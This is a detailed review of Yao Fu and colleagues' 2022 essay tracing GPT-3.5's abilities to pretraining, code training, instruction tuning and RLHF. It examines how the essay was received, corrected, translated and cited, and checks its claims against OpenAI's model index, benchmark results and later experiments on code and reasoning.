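# How Yao Fu's 2022 essay on the sources of GPT's abilities was received, and how its claims have held up

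## What did the essay claim, and how did readers receive it?

In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to work out from public clues how OpenAI's language models had gained their abilities. Yao Fu, then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, wrote the essay with Hao Peng and Tushar Khot at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory. Fu began writing on 8 December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, put the text on a public Notion page on 11 December and kept editing it until 16 May 2023. The three had already published a related essay on emergent abilities on 20 November, written during an internship at the same institute (Fu, Khot and Peng, 2022).

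A GPT-style model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The result, called a base model, continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on example instructions paired with good responses. They often also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. In-context learning means doing a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Chain-of-thought is reasoning written out step by step before the answer. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, though they dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly.

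Researchers had to guess how ChatGPT was made because OpenAI had described earlier models but not ChatGPT itself. The company had published papers on GPT-3 in 2020, on Codex (a GPT model trained further on program code) in 2021 and on instruction tuning in March 2022. Outside developers could use several later models, including code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, through OpenAI's programming interface, or API. These and the first ChatGPT models make up the GPT-3.5 family. OpenAI outlined how they were related in its "Model index for researchers", a short page that it has since withdrawn. ChatGPT was not available through the API, so nobody outside the company could easily run it on standard tests. Fu and his co-authors admitted that their comparison of the newest models rested on the "collective experiences of the community" and was not statistically strict.

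Fu and his co-authors wrote that they wanted to make large language models more transparent and to give the open-source community a roadmap for reproducing GPT-3.5. The second aim explains the essay's layout. Its central table matches each ability with an OpenAI model, a training method, a paper and the nearest open-source equivalent, which for the original GPT-3 was Meta's OPT. For code-davinci-002, which they considered the strongest model in the family, the table has two question marks in place of an open-source equivalent.

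### The map of abilities

By Fu and colleagues' reconstruction, OpenAI trained some versions of GPT-3 on code and tuned others on instructions, then combined the two approaches in code-davinci-002. They describe the later models, including ChatGPT, as tuned descendants of that one. They assign each ability to the stage at which they think it arose, and they grade some of their claims in an FAQ at the end.

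| Ability | Stage that the authors credit | Grade in the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text, world knowledge, in-context learning | Pretraining | None |
| Following instructions, including new kinds | Instruction tuning | "Conclusion", for the new kinds |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Probably training on code | "Hypothesis we tend to believe" |
| Safe, balanced and informative answers | RLHF | None |

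The essay defines a "conclusion" as a claim backed by many pieces of evidence, and counts at least four papers in support of the one about new kinds of instruction. A "hypothesis" has positive evidence that is not strong enough. An "educated guess" has no hard evidence, only certain factors that suggest it. One such guess is that GPT-3.5 was built from a larger base model than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

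The authors make another claim that applies to the whole table. They hold that instruction tuning and RLHF only bring out abilities the base model already has, mostly because the tuning data are so small beside the pretraining data. They call this unlocking claim "a strong hypothesis, very strong such that it is hard not to believe", a grade that isn't on their scale. By their own definitions, the claim still falls short of a conclusion, but the wording makes it easy for readers to treat it as one.

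The claims in the ungraded rows are also somewhat uncertain. The authors trace world knowledge to the 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text, and suppose that the model needs its large size to store that knowledge. They can name the training stage that produces in-context learning but not the mechanism, whose source they call "still elusive". They attribute to RLHF longer answers, even-handed treatment of political events, refusal of improper questions and refusal of questions beyond the model's knowledge. The last surprised them most, because RLHF was meant to make answers safe, not to teach a model the limits of what it knows.

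They also describe how tuning a model to human preferences can lower its performance on some tasks, a loss that OpenAI's researchers had named the alignment tax. According to the essay, text-davinci-002 lost some of its in-context learning ability, text-davinci-003 recovered part of it, and ChatGPT lost nearly all of it in exchange for the ability to keep track of a dialogue.

Later researchers cited the essay most pointedly for its proposal that chain-of-thought reasoning is a by-product of training on code (the code hypothesis). The authors write that the original GPT-3 had no code training and could not do chain-of-thought, while Google's PaLM, with about 5 per cent code in its training data, could, as could code-davinci-002 and its descendants. The code in the Codex paper came to 159 gigabytes, about 28 per cent of the size of GPT-3's whole training set. The authors also cite HELM, a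 large Stanford evaluation of language models, which found strong language reasoning in models trained on code. Their intuition is that writing a procedure in a programming language resembles solving a task one step at a time.

None of this isolates the effect of code training, because the models in the list came from different companies and differed in size, training text and tuning. The essay itself calls every item a correlation, says there is "still no hard evidence" that code is the cause, and describes the source of chain-of-thought as an open research problem. It also suggests a better test, which nobody had run, comparing code-cushman-001 (an early Codex model), Google's T5 and its instruction-tuned version Flan-T5. These models are close in size and, according to the essay, differ mainly in code training and instruction tuning.

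### Corrections after release

A note at the top of the essay asks readers to object wherever they find the evidence too weak, and specialists did so. Fu and colleagues thank five people for suggestions made after release: Raj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute, Peter Liu and Denny Zhou of Google Brain, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University and Aman Madaan of Carnegie Mellon University. A February 2023 repost, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), shows some of the changes because the strike-out marks were evidently lost in copying, leaving the old wording next to the new.

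The correction that most affected the argument came from Zhou, a co-author of the original chain-of-thought paper. The first text said that text-davinci-001, a model tuned on instructions before code-davinci-002 existed, cannot do chain-of-thought. The corrected text says that it can, but significantly worse. The essay had relied partly on the original claim to rule out instruction tuning as the source of step-by-step reasoning, which left code as the "number one suspect". If text-davinci-001 can reason in steps, even badly, the comparison shows a difference in how well the models reason rather than in whether they can. Code might still explain the improvement, but the case for code as the origin of the ability is weaker.

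The correction was also incomplete. A few paragraphs earlier, the repost still includes the unqualified statement that text-davinci-001 "cannot do chain-of-thought reasoning". The authors also presume in one place that this model was not tuned on code, but in another they changed "text-only" to "text-mainly" and allowed for a mixture of text and code. If text-davinci-001 was also trained on code, it is a poor example of a model trained without it.

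The authors also corrected the context window of code-davinci-002, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 4,096 tokens to 8,192. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, and they had used the difference to argue that OpenAI had not simply continued training GPT-3, since a model of its design is hard to extend to longer texts. The corrected figure makes the gap fourfold instead of twofold, which strengthens their argument.

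Liu added that training on code might also teach a model to handle long-range dependencies. He pointed out that predicting the next token of ordinary language is "usually very local", whereas code often requires a model to look far back, to close a bracket or to use a function defined much earlier. Fu contributed an idea about hierarchy in object-oriented programs and left testing to future work. The essay's summary table qualifies the long-range ability with "probably".

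Most of the smaller edits made the claims more cautious. The authors had written that if GPT-3 already contained the abilities in question, OPT should contain them too. They changed this to "might be partially in OPT", and noted on 23 December that Meta had meanwhile tuned OPT itself.

### The Chinese version

Fu and colleagues finished a Chinese version on 18 December, a week after the English, with Zhijiang Guo of the University of Cambridge as co-translator. Its title, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (2022), means roughly "Taking apart GPT-3.5 and tracing the origins of its abilities". The translators asked readers to report clumsy phrasing, and asked anyone reposting the text to credit it at the top rather than in small print at the end.

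They wrote for a wider audience than the English text suggests. An appendix lists nine technical terms in both languages, with a one-line explanation of each. It defines an emergent ability as one that appears only when a model is large enough, and alignment as getting a machine to produce sentences that match human expectations and values. A note explains that Darth Vader, who appears in an example about what ChatGPT believes, is a character in Star Wars.

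Some examples are entirely different in the English and Chinese versions. To show that GPT-3.5 could reason well where vagueness does no harm, the English version uses a pizza recipe, in which either sausage or pineapple will do. The Chinese version uses tofu pudding, which can be salty or sweet.

Other differences make some claims sound more certain in Chinese and others more certain in English. The English text says code-davinci-002 may have grown from "some other models with unknown training procedures", while the Chinese text says it may have grown from a model larger than the first GPT-3. The translators also left out mixture-of-experts, a design that lets a model have many more parameters for the same amount of computation, and the only item in the English list that bore directly on size. In the FAQ, however, the English guess is that the base model was larger than GPT-3, while the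 Chinese guess is only that it was a different large model. Readers of one version could therefore have a firmer idea of GPT-3.5's size than readers of the other, depending on which page they remembered.

The Chinese translation states the unlocking claim less strongly. "Very strong such that it is hard not to believe" became 比较强的假设, "a fairly strong hypothesis", which fits the authors' own scale better. The translation also applies Zhou's correction more consistently, describing text-davinci-001 as weak at chain-of-thought where the English still says it cannot do it. On code, the translators stated explicitly that the correlations are not necessarily causal. They made other claims stronger. The English calls it likely that OpenAI had already tested internet search internally, citing its 2021 WebGPT paper, and the Chinese states this as fact. The English says "it turns out later" that GPT-3's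 early abilities were important foundations, while the Chinese says that later experiments proved GPT-3's very strong potential.

### Readers, reposts and slides

The authors invited discussion on Twitter, but little of it, or of any discussion on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, is publicly available. One tweet survives on a bookmarking site. In it, Chapman (2022), a writer on AI and philosophy, wrote on 15 December that the little information available about how ChatGPT was built did not make clear why it was so much more capable than earlier models, and recommended the essay for "some interesting hypotheses". That is a fair description of the essay, but one tweet does not show what readers in general thought.

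Better evidence of the essay's reception comes from bloggers, who copied both the Chinese and English versions in full. The Chinese version, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源*, appeared on the developer site cnblogs in a series of programming notes on Python. The February 2023 repost of the English version changed "GPT" in the title to "ChatGPT" and was tagged "tech-report" and "tutorial".

Teachers also used the essay. Chenghao Yang of the University of Chicago made a sixteen-slide deck, *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, from materials "mostly based on Yao Fu's blog" and his own reading. He redrew the essay's family tree and kept its hedge on the claim that instruction tuning unlocks existing abilities, writing that it "very likely" injects no new ones. Under "How is Code Training helpful?" he gave the analogies with programming and the HELM result as answers, but left out the essay's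 caution that these are only correlations. He also listed the loss of in-context learning as the alignment tax of RLHF, although in the essay the loss begins with supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, partly reverses it. Slides leave little room for qualifications, and he may have supplied them aloud.

Matt Rickard's blog post *GPT Lineage* (22 January 2023), a short primer on the differences between OpenAI's models, went further. It credits Fu near the top. Rickard wrote that none of the models before Codex, including InstructGPT, had chain-of-thought reasoning, and that there is "something special about code". InstructGPT is OpenAI's name for its instruction-tuned models, which include text-davinci-001, so Rickard was repeating the statement that Zhou had corrected the month before, without the warning about causes.

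Some readers kept the essay's doubts. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a student-style summary, reproduces the table and the conclusions almost word for word, then lists the origin of chain-of-thought among the "questions to be answered". A footnote describes some of the proposed causes as "not proved".

Chinese scholars also read the essay carefully. Yan Hang, Gao Yang and colleagues (2023) surveyed the data and designs behind base models in the *Proceedings of the Frontier Forum*, from the national conference on computational linguistics held in Harbin that August. They reprinted Fu's family tree as a figure and reported his observation that OpenAI's models improved sharply once their training included code, but they called this a conjecture for which there was not yet very direct evidence. They still recommended including code in pretraining, for separate reasons. Writing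 code is a valuable skill in itself, they argued, and it gives a model a way to act on the world.

### From hypothesis to "verified"

The code hypothesis changed most in academic citations. The clearest case is *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), for which Ma, Yu and colleagues trained models with and without code. To motivate the experiment, they wrote in their introduction that the HELM team and Fu's team had "verified" from experiments that models trained on code reason strongly. They concluded, "Therefore, code data is essential for model reasoning."

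Neither "verified" nor "essential" is accurate. The essay reports no experiment designed to test the effect of code; it collects other people's results, along with a benchmark score from the authors' own institute. Even if "verified" only means that code-trained models have been observed to reason well, it does not follow that code is "essential". A trait that good reasoners share may be a cause of their reasoning, or merely something that capable laboratories were doing at the same time. Fu and his co-authors had made the same point about their own list.

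Later in the same paper, in the section on related work, Ma and colleagues also say that earlier studies have only pointed out that code "may be the key" to better reasoning. They note that the models in those studies differed in size and data, and that some training details were unknown, which makes the exact effect of code difficult to determine. This is close to the essay's own position. That uncertainty is also why their experiment was worth doing, and the introduction would have made a better case for the experiment by saying so.

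Papers citing the essay did not become steadily more confident in its claims about code and reasoning. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim et al., 2024) accurately cites it for the statement that adding code "has been claimed to improve" general reasoning. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (Matarazzo and Torlone, 2025) still treats the role of code in chain-of-thought as a hypothesis to explore. But *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu et al., September 2025) says recent work "has found" that training on code can improve reasoning even on tasks unrelated to programming. For pretraining, it cites Fu and Khot alongside a paper by Ma and others.

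By then there were experiments to cite, so the sentence as a whole is easier to defend than Ma and colleagues' introduction. The essay is still the wrong support for "found", because in 2022 it was only a hypothesis that code helps at all. Waheed and colleagues do keep the word "hypothesized", but they apply it to the reasons why code helps, such as its logical consistency and lack of ambiguity.

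## How much of its account of OpenAI's models was right?

The family tree that readers reprinted and redrew mixes facts OpenAI had published with guesses by Fu and his co-authors. Nearly all the published facts came from OpenAI's model index. Until OpenAI posted that page, outsiders did not know the name GPT-3.5 or that text-davinci-002 no longer belonged to the GPT-3 generation. Even the essay's dates match the index, including July 2020 for the GPT-3 paper, which first appeared in May.

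### The family tree

OpenAI wrote in the index that it had trained the GPT-3.5 models on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It disclosed little else about how they were developed from earlier models.

| Model | OpenAI's description in the index | What the essay added |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | A base model | It combines the code and instruction branches of GPT-3, and probably did not start from the original GPT-3 |
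| text-davinci-002 | An InstructGPT model based on code-davinci-002 | Tuning cost it some in-context learning |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002 | OpenAI tuned it from code-davinci-002 and recovered part of the loss |
| ChatGPT | In a later version of the page, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 is an improvement on text-davinci-003 | It is a separate RLHF variant of code-davinci-002 |

OpenAI also said that it tuned text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". This is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters scored 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003 it used RLHF in the usual sense, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In RLHF, raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language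 model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Fu and his co-authors correctly described text-davinci-002 as a supervised model and text-davinci-003 as an RLHF model. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a comparison of the two by the data-labelling company Scale AI, draws the same distinction and refers readers to the index.

Without the index, people were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained its models. One writer on an AI safety forum published an analysis of text-davinci-002's tendency to repeat the same few answers, and blamed RLHF in the title. The writer later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model, and apologised for spreading the error. Nobody had objected during months of discussions about the model with dozens of people. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's InstructGPT paper describes RLHF,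 and only a side note in a blog post mentioned that the API models used a "similar but slightly different" method.

The essay makes a smaller error on the same point when it says that OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 partly on "self-generated completions". According to the index, the completions came from all of OpenAI's models, and Jan Leike of OpenAI told a questioner that few if any came from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned to imitate behaviour produced by RLHF. That would weaken the essay's comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which is its basis for crediting most of the new behaviour to RLHF. OpenAI also warned in the index that it generally used the best data available at the time, so two models could differ in data as well as method.

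The last two rows of the table are less certain than they look in a diagram. "An improvement on" could mean that OpenAI continued training the older model, or only that the newer product was better. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, took it in the first sense and drew a chain from text-davinci-002 through text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo, whereas Fu and his co-authors had drawn separate branches. Nothing OpenAI published shows which version is right. Ye and colleagues were more careful about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. They drew it as a dashed arrow because OpenAI had not explained how the training of the two series differed.

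The essay contradicts itself on code-davinci-002. Fu and colleagues call it "the base model" but elsewhere say it was very likely trained on text and code and "then tuned on instructions". Their evidence for the tuning is that code-cushman-001 could reason but was poor at plain text, text-davinci-001 was the reverse, and code-davinci-002 could do both. But better pretraining, on more text and more code, would also produce a model that could do both.

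Within months, Fu, Peng and Khot seem to have dropped the idea that code-davinci-002 had been instruction-tuned. *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou et al., 2023), a set of reasoning tests by all three and others, lists the model as "Base", which it defines as a model straight after pretraining. The label matters for the unlocking claim, because comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 shows the effect of instruction tuning only if code-davinci-002 had not already had any.

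### What GPT-3 had read

Fu and his co-authors compared the training data and context windows of code-davinci-002 and GPT-3 to argue that the two models had different starting points. They wrote that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on C4 from 2016 to 2019, but OpenAI did not use C4, which is Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), describes OpenAI's own filtering of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of C4, reports that OpenAI took 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019 and filtered them from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The essay gives the correct proportions for the training mix: 60 per cent from the crawl, 22 per cent from WebText2, 16 per cent from books and 3 per cent from Wikipedia.

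The mix-up barely affects the argument about dates, since code-davinci-002 had seen text from 2021 whichever crawl it came from. But the newer text does not prove that the model was new, because OpenAI could have continued training an old one on it. The error does more damage to the authors' proposed test for separating code training from instruction tuning. They chose code-cushman-001, T5 and Flan-T5 partly because they believed all three had learned from C4, but code-cushman-001 had not.

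The 570 gigabytes also cover only the crawl, but the essay treats them as all of GPT-3's training data. Its figure of 28 per cent for the size of the Codex code collection relative to GPT-3's full training data is therefore too high. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex paper, gives a different ratio when measured in tokens, since it reports training for 100 billion, a third of GPT-3's 300 billion.

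Whether GPT-3 was trained on any code matters more, because the code hypothesis starts from the statement that it was not. Chen and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was "not explicitly trained for code generation", yet they had found early on that it could write simple programs from a description in Python. Its web training data must have included some code, though it did not learn much from it. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, while GPT-J, a much smaller open model whose training data included 8 per cent code from GitHub, solved 11.4 per cent, and the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 per cent. It would have been accurate to say that GPT-3 was trained on hardly any code, which makes it a weaker control than a model trained on none.

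A later copy of OpenAI's model list gives code-davinci-002 a context window of 8,001 tokens, slightly below the essay's corrected figure of 8,192, but either is far longer than GPT-3's. The same list gives text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 only 4,097 tokens, although text-davinci-002 descends from code-davinci-002, so the advertised limit may partly reflect how OpenAI chose to serve a model. The difficulty that Fu and his co-authors pointed to arises when a model handles longer texts than it saw in training, and OpenAI could have avoided it by training GPT-3 further on longer texts.

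The Codex paper offers some indirect support for the idea that OpenAI trained its next code model from scratch instead of building on the original GPT-3. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained GPT model made Codex quicker to train but no better, which gave OpenAI less reason to reuse GPT-3. A different base is therefore plausible but unproven.

### Was the base model larger?

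The FAQ's guess conflates a different base model with a larger one, but a different model isn't necessarily larger. The essay's only argument about size is that OpenAI might have used a mixture-of-experts design, and the authors had no evidence that it did.

OpenAI has published no parameter count for any GPT-3.5 model, and in May 2023 Fu and colleagues put a question mark in the size column for all of them. A University of Toronto lecture slide describes code-davinci-002 as "a 175B (GPT-3 sized) model", but the Codex paper it cites covers models of only up to 12 billion parameters. The slide shows what people assumed about the model, and is no better as evidence than the essay's opposite guess.

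Ye and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo might be smaller than text-davinci-003, because it did worse on some tasks and OpenAI charged a tenth of the price for it. This would not establish the size of code-davinci-002, but it would raise a problem for the family tree. Further tuning does not normally shrink a model, so a smaller gpt-3.5-turbo could not be code-davinci-002 with extra training. OpenAI would have had to compress the older model or start from another. In the Hub paper, Fu and his colleagues nevertheless call it a "fact" that gpt-3.5-turbo is an RLHF model based on code-davinci-002.

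### Which model was strongest?

The essay ranks code-davinci-002 above every later model for natural language and attributes the difference to the alignment tax. The Hub paper's accuracy scores support most of this for the models that developers could test in December 2022.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (language and logic puzzles) |
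|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 73.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.9 | 67.3 | 70.1 |

Supervised tuning came with lower scores on all three tests, and the largest drop was 11 points in mathematics. Text-davinci-003 recovered all of the loss on MMLU and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, much as the essay describes. By the following spring, gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher than code-davinci-002 on two of the three tests, and slightly higher on HumanEval as well, at 48.1 against 47.0. The loss from tuning a model to human preferences was therefore not fixed. The comparison is rough, because Fu and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo themselves on the tests in the table and took the other models' scores from earlier papers. All the scores come from prompts that contain worked examples, which they chose so as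 not to put base models at a disadvantage.

Ye and colleagues at Fudan University tested six models on 21 language-understanding datasets, with zero, one or three examples in the prompt. They also concluded that there was an alignment tax, because text-davinci-002 beat code-davinci-002 on only two kinds of task and was level or worse on the rest, particularly when the prompt contained examples. They found text-davinci-003 about equal to text-davinci-002 on most tasks, a smaller recovery than the Hub's scores suggest.

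Their results go against another of the essay's distinctions. Fu and his co-authors wrote that code-davinci-002 was better with examples in the prompt and text-davinci-002 better without them. In the Fudan tests without examples, code-davinci-002 did best of all the models in reading comprehension and in both kinds of sentiment analysis. But the researchers had picked the three best-performing prompts for each dataset, and a base model's performance depends heavily on how the prompt is phrased. When they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts, the original GPT-3 often produced nothing they could score.

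The Fudan figures for code-davinci-002 are also the least reliable in the study, because they come from only 100 questions per dataset, while text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo were tested on the full datasets. On 100 questions, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so small leads could be due to chance. The row for SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, also appears to contain a copying error. Its three-example results for code-davinci-002 are identical to two decimal places under two scoring rules, only one of which gives credit for partly correct answers.

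### Did ChatGPT lose in-context learning?

The essay's boldest comparison is that ChatGPT lost nearly all of its in-context learning, a claim based on the impression that examples in the prompt affected ChatGPT less than they affected text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues measured the effect for gpt-3.5-turbo, and the table shows their scores with zero, one and three examples. ACE 2005 tests how well a model finds and classifies names in text.

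| Model | SQuAD 1.1 (0 / 1 / 3 examples) | ACE 2005 (0 / 1 / 3 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 83.6 / 86.6 / 86.6 | 25.1 / 53.7 / 67.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 / 58.8 / 82.7 | 35.5 / 45.8 / 35.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 / 88.2 / 89.6 | 36.9 / 43.4 / 54.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.3 / 80.3 / 80.7 | 32.7 / 39.4 / 48.5 |

Adding three examples to the prompt raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by 25 points on SQuAD and 16 on ACE, compared with 23 and 17 for text-davinci-003. On CoNLL 2003, another test of finding names, gpt-3.5-turbo gained twice as much as text-davinci-003. These gains show that gpt-3.5-turbo had not lost nearly all its in-context learning.

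Ye and colleagues had a more modest explanation for the jump on SQuAD. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo tended to answer in full sentences, which often contained the right words but scored badly, and the examples led it to give short phrases instead. So the gain may have come mostly from the change in format. It still counts as in-context learning as Brown and colleagues used the term, since they deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. Either way, the examples changed what the model did, which Fu and his co-authors had doubted.

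The ACE scores fit the rest of their account better. With three examples, code-davinci-002 is far ahead, text-davinci-002 is far behind, and text-davinci-003 is in between. On CoNLL, though, code-davinci-002 fell from 73 with one example to 55 with three, below all three of the later models. The scores still support a weaker version of the claim, that tuning often reduced what a model could do with examples and that the size of the reduction depended on the task.

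### What nobody can now rerun

Larger samples would settle several of these points, but OpenAI has withdrawn code-davinci-002, the model that matters most. Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, noted in March that OpenAI was closing access to Codex, which people were using for "all sorts of other purposes" besides code. Some users kept access for longer, since OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of the model on 2 June.

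The similarly named davinci-002 cannot take its place. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page calls it a replacement for the old GPT-3 base models and marks it as deprecated too. Microsoft's *davinci 002* listing calls it "a smaller, faster model". OpenAI still offered GPT-3.5 Turbo in mid-2026, but its *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives a context window of 16,385 tokens, so this is a later version than the one the Fudan group tested in March 2023.

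Archived copies preserve the wording of the model index but don't show whether "an improvement on" meant further training, and OpenAI no longer maintains a page where it might explain the phrase. The claim about ChatGPT's in-context learning is even harder to check because it concerned the December 2022 version, which OpenAI never offered through the API. The scores for gpt-3.5-turbo are the nearest substitute.

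## Does training on code teach a model to reason?

Nobody outside OpenAI can now run code-davinci-002, so researchers have tested the code hypothesis on their own smaller models. The hypothesis combines three claims that need different evidence: that a model must see code to do chain-of-thought at all, that code improves reasoning, and that code explains the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. Most of the experiments test whether code improves reasoning, and most have the model give only a final answer, without writing out any steps.

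### What comparing existing models could show

Fu and colleagues attributed reasoning ability to code training mainly by elimination, because it was the main difference they could name between code-davinci-002 and the OpenAI models that were weaker at reasoning. But code-davinci-002 also had newer data, a longer context window and probably a different base model, and any of these could have come with better pretraining in general. Their evidence from Google's PaLM is also imprecise, since the English version of the essay gives the share of code in PaLM's training data as 5 per cent in one place and 8 per cent in another.

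One of their comparisons is harder to dismiss because model size cannot explain it. They noted that text-davinci-001 sometimes reasoned worse than code-cushman-001, a smaller model. But instruction tuning might explain the gap, since it can lower a model's scores on some tasks and only text-davinci-001 had gone through it.

Comparisons between open models have similar problems. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, point out that Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two also differ in their total amount of training. They also cite a comparison of existing models by Coda-Forno and others that found no benefit from code on tests drawn from cognitive psychology. Models trained without code have become unusual. Code made up 4.5 per cent of the training data for Llama 2 and 17 per cent for Llama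 3.

One model that wrote useful chains of reasoning without any training on code would refute the claim that code is necessary. Text-davinci-001 comes close, because it could reason in steps, though badly. However, OpenAI never documented how much code it was trained on.

### A first experiment

Ma and colleagues compared Chinese models with 2.6 billion parameters. The text-only model was PanGu, which another team had trained on 100 gigabytes of text. Ma and colleagues trained a similar model from scratch on 100 gigabytes of comparable text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python. They also included a 13-billion-parameter PanGu in the comparison. For multiple-choice questions, they put each option into a sentence and took the sentence to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

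| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.36 | 45.45 | 40.90 |
| JEC-QA (Chinese law exam) | 27.00 | 27.00 | 28.70 |
| ScienceQA | 45.93 | 45.18 | 46.06 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | 32.24 | 35.52 | 36.12 |
| CosQA (does this code answer the question?) | 47.01 | 46.85 | 50.50 |

The model with code beat the text-only model of the same size in every row, but by very little. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions, and the model with code got one more right. CosQA is a yes-or-no test, so random guessing would score 50. The E-KAR scores are consistent with a test of 335 questions. The gap would then be 13 questions, or about one standard error if the two models' errors were independent.

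Ma and colleagues also noted that the small model with code mostly beat the 13-billion-parameter model, and suggested that adding code may sometimes help more than adding parameters. But the larger PanGu beat the smaller one on only two of the five tests. If five times as many parameters made so little difference, the tests may not be sensitive enough to measure the effect of code either.

They then tested chain-of-thought by putting a written explanation into the prompt along with the question.

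| Test | Model | Without reasoning steps | With reasoning steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Text only | 45.93 | 68.76 | 22.83 |
| ScienceQA | Text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | 24.24 |
| E-KAR | Text only | 32.24 | 69.55 | 37.31 |
| E-KAR | Text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | 36.72 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that the model trained with code "can better use CoT information". That fits ScienceQA, where it gained 1.4 points more than the text-only model. On E-KAR, however, the text-only model gained slightly more, and the model trained with code finished ahead only because it had started ahead. Both models evidently made good use of reasoning that someone else had written. The essay's claim is about models that write the reasoning themselves, which neither model had to do here.

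The models in the comparison also differed in more than whether their training data included code. Petty and colleagues observe that the model with code trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. Nearly 60 per cent more training might have improved the scores whatever the extra data contained. They also note that the models had different attention heads and optimiser settings. The tokenizers differed too, with vocabularies of 130,044 and 40,000 entries, which could affect a method that picks answers by comparing the probabilities of sentences.

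Ma and colleagues wrote that code caused almost no harm on other tasks, but on DuReader, a reading test, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 15.29 to 8.73. The advantage on analogies disappeared after instruction tuning that included code. The model pretrained on code then scored between 27.2 and 28.7 on E-KAR, an analogy test, depending on how the tuning data were mixed, and the model pretrained on text alone scored 28.7.

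### Holding the amount of data fixed

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at the AI company Cohere removed the largest of these confounds in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2025). They pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In their simplest experiment, they trained six of the smaller models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the tokens.

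The model trained on 25 per cent code did best on reasoning, scoring on average 3.4 per cent higher than the model without code. This is a relative increase, equal to less than two points on a score of about 50. Reasoning scores stayed roughly level up to 75 per cent code and then dropped sharply, and the model trained only on code scored 18.3 per cent below the model without code. Knowledge of facts fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and 31 per cent at 75 per cent. Every token of code replaced a token of text, so some loss of knowledge is unsurprising, and the gain in reasoning is more impressive because the model was trained on less text.

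They got larger gains by training on code first and then on text. The table gives average reasoning scores for four 470-million-parameter models, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The second column of scores was measured after a "cooldown", a final 40 billion tokens of training in which they gave more weight to high-quality text, mathematics and instructions, and code made up a fifth of the data.

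| Main training | Before cooldown | After cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half text, half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half text, half code, then 90 per cent text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All code, then 90 per cent text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

Their headline improvement of 8.2 per cent is the step from 49.0 to 53.0. After cooldown, the 4.0-point lead shrank to 0.8, and the two other models with code fell behind the one that had begun with text only. On factual knowledge, that model moved slightly ahead, scoring 11.1 against 10.9 for the model that reasoned best. Aryabumi and colleagues still recommend including code at every stage. Some evidence supports this, since the reasoning of the model in the third row did not improve when its cooldown left out code.

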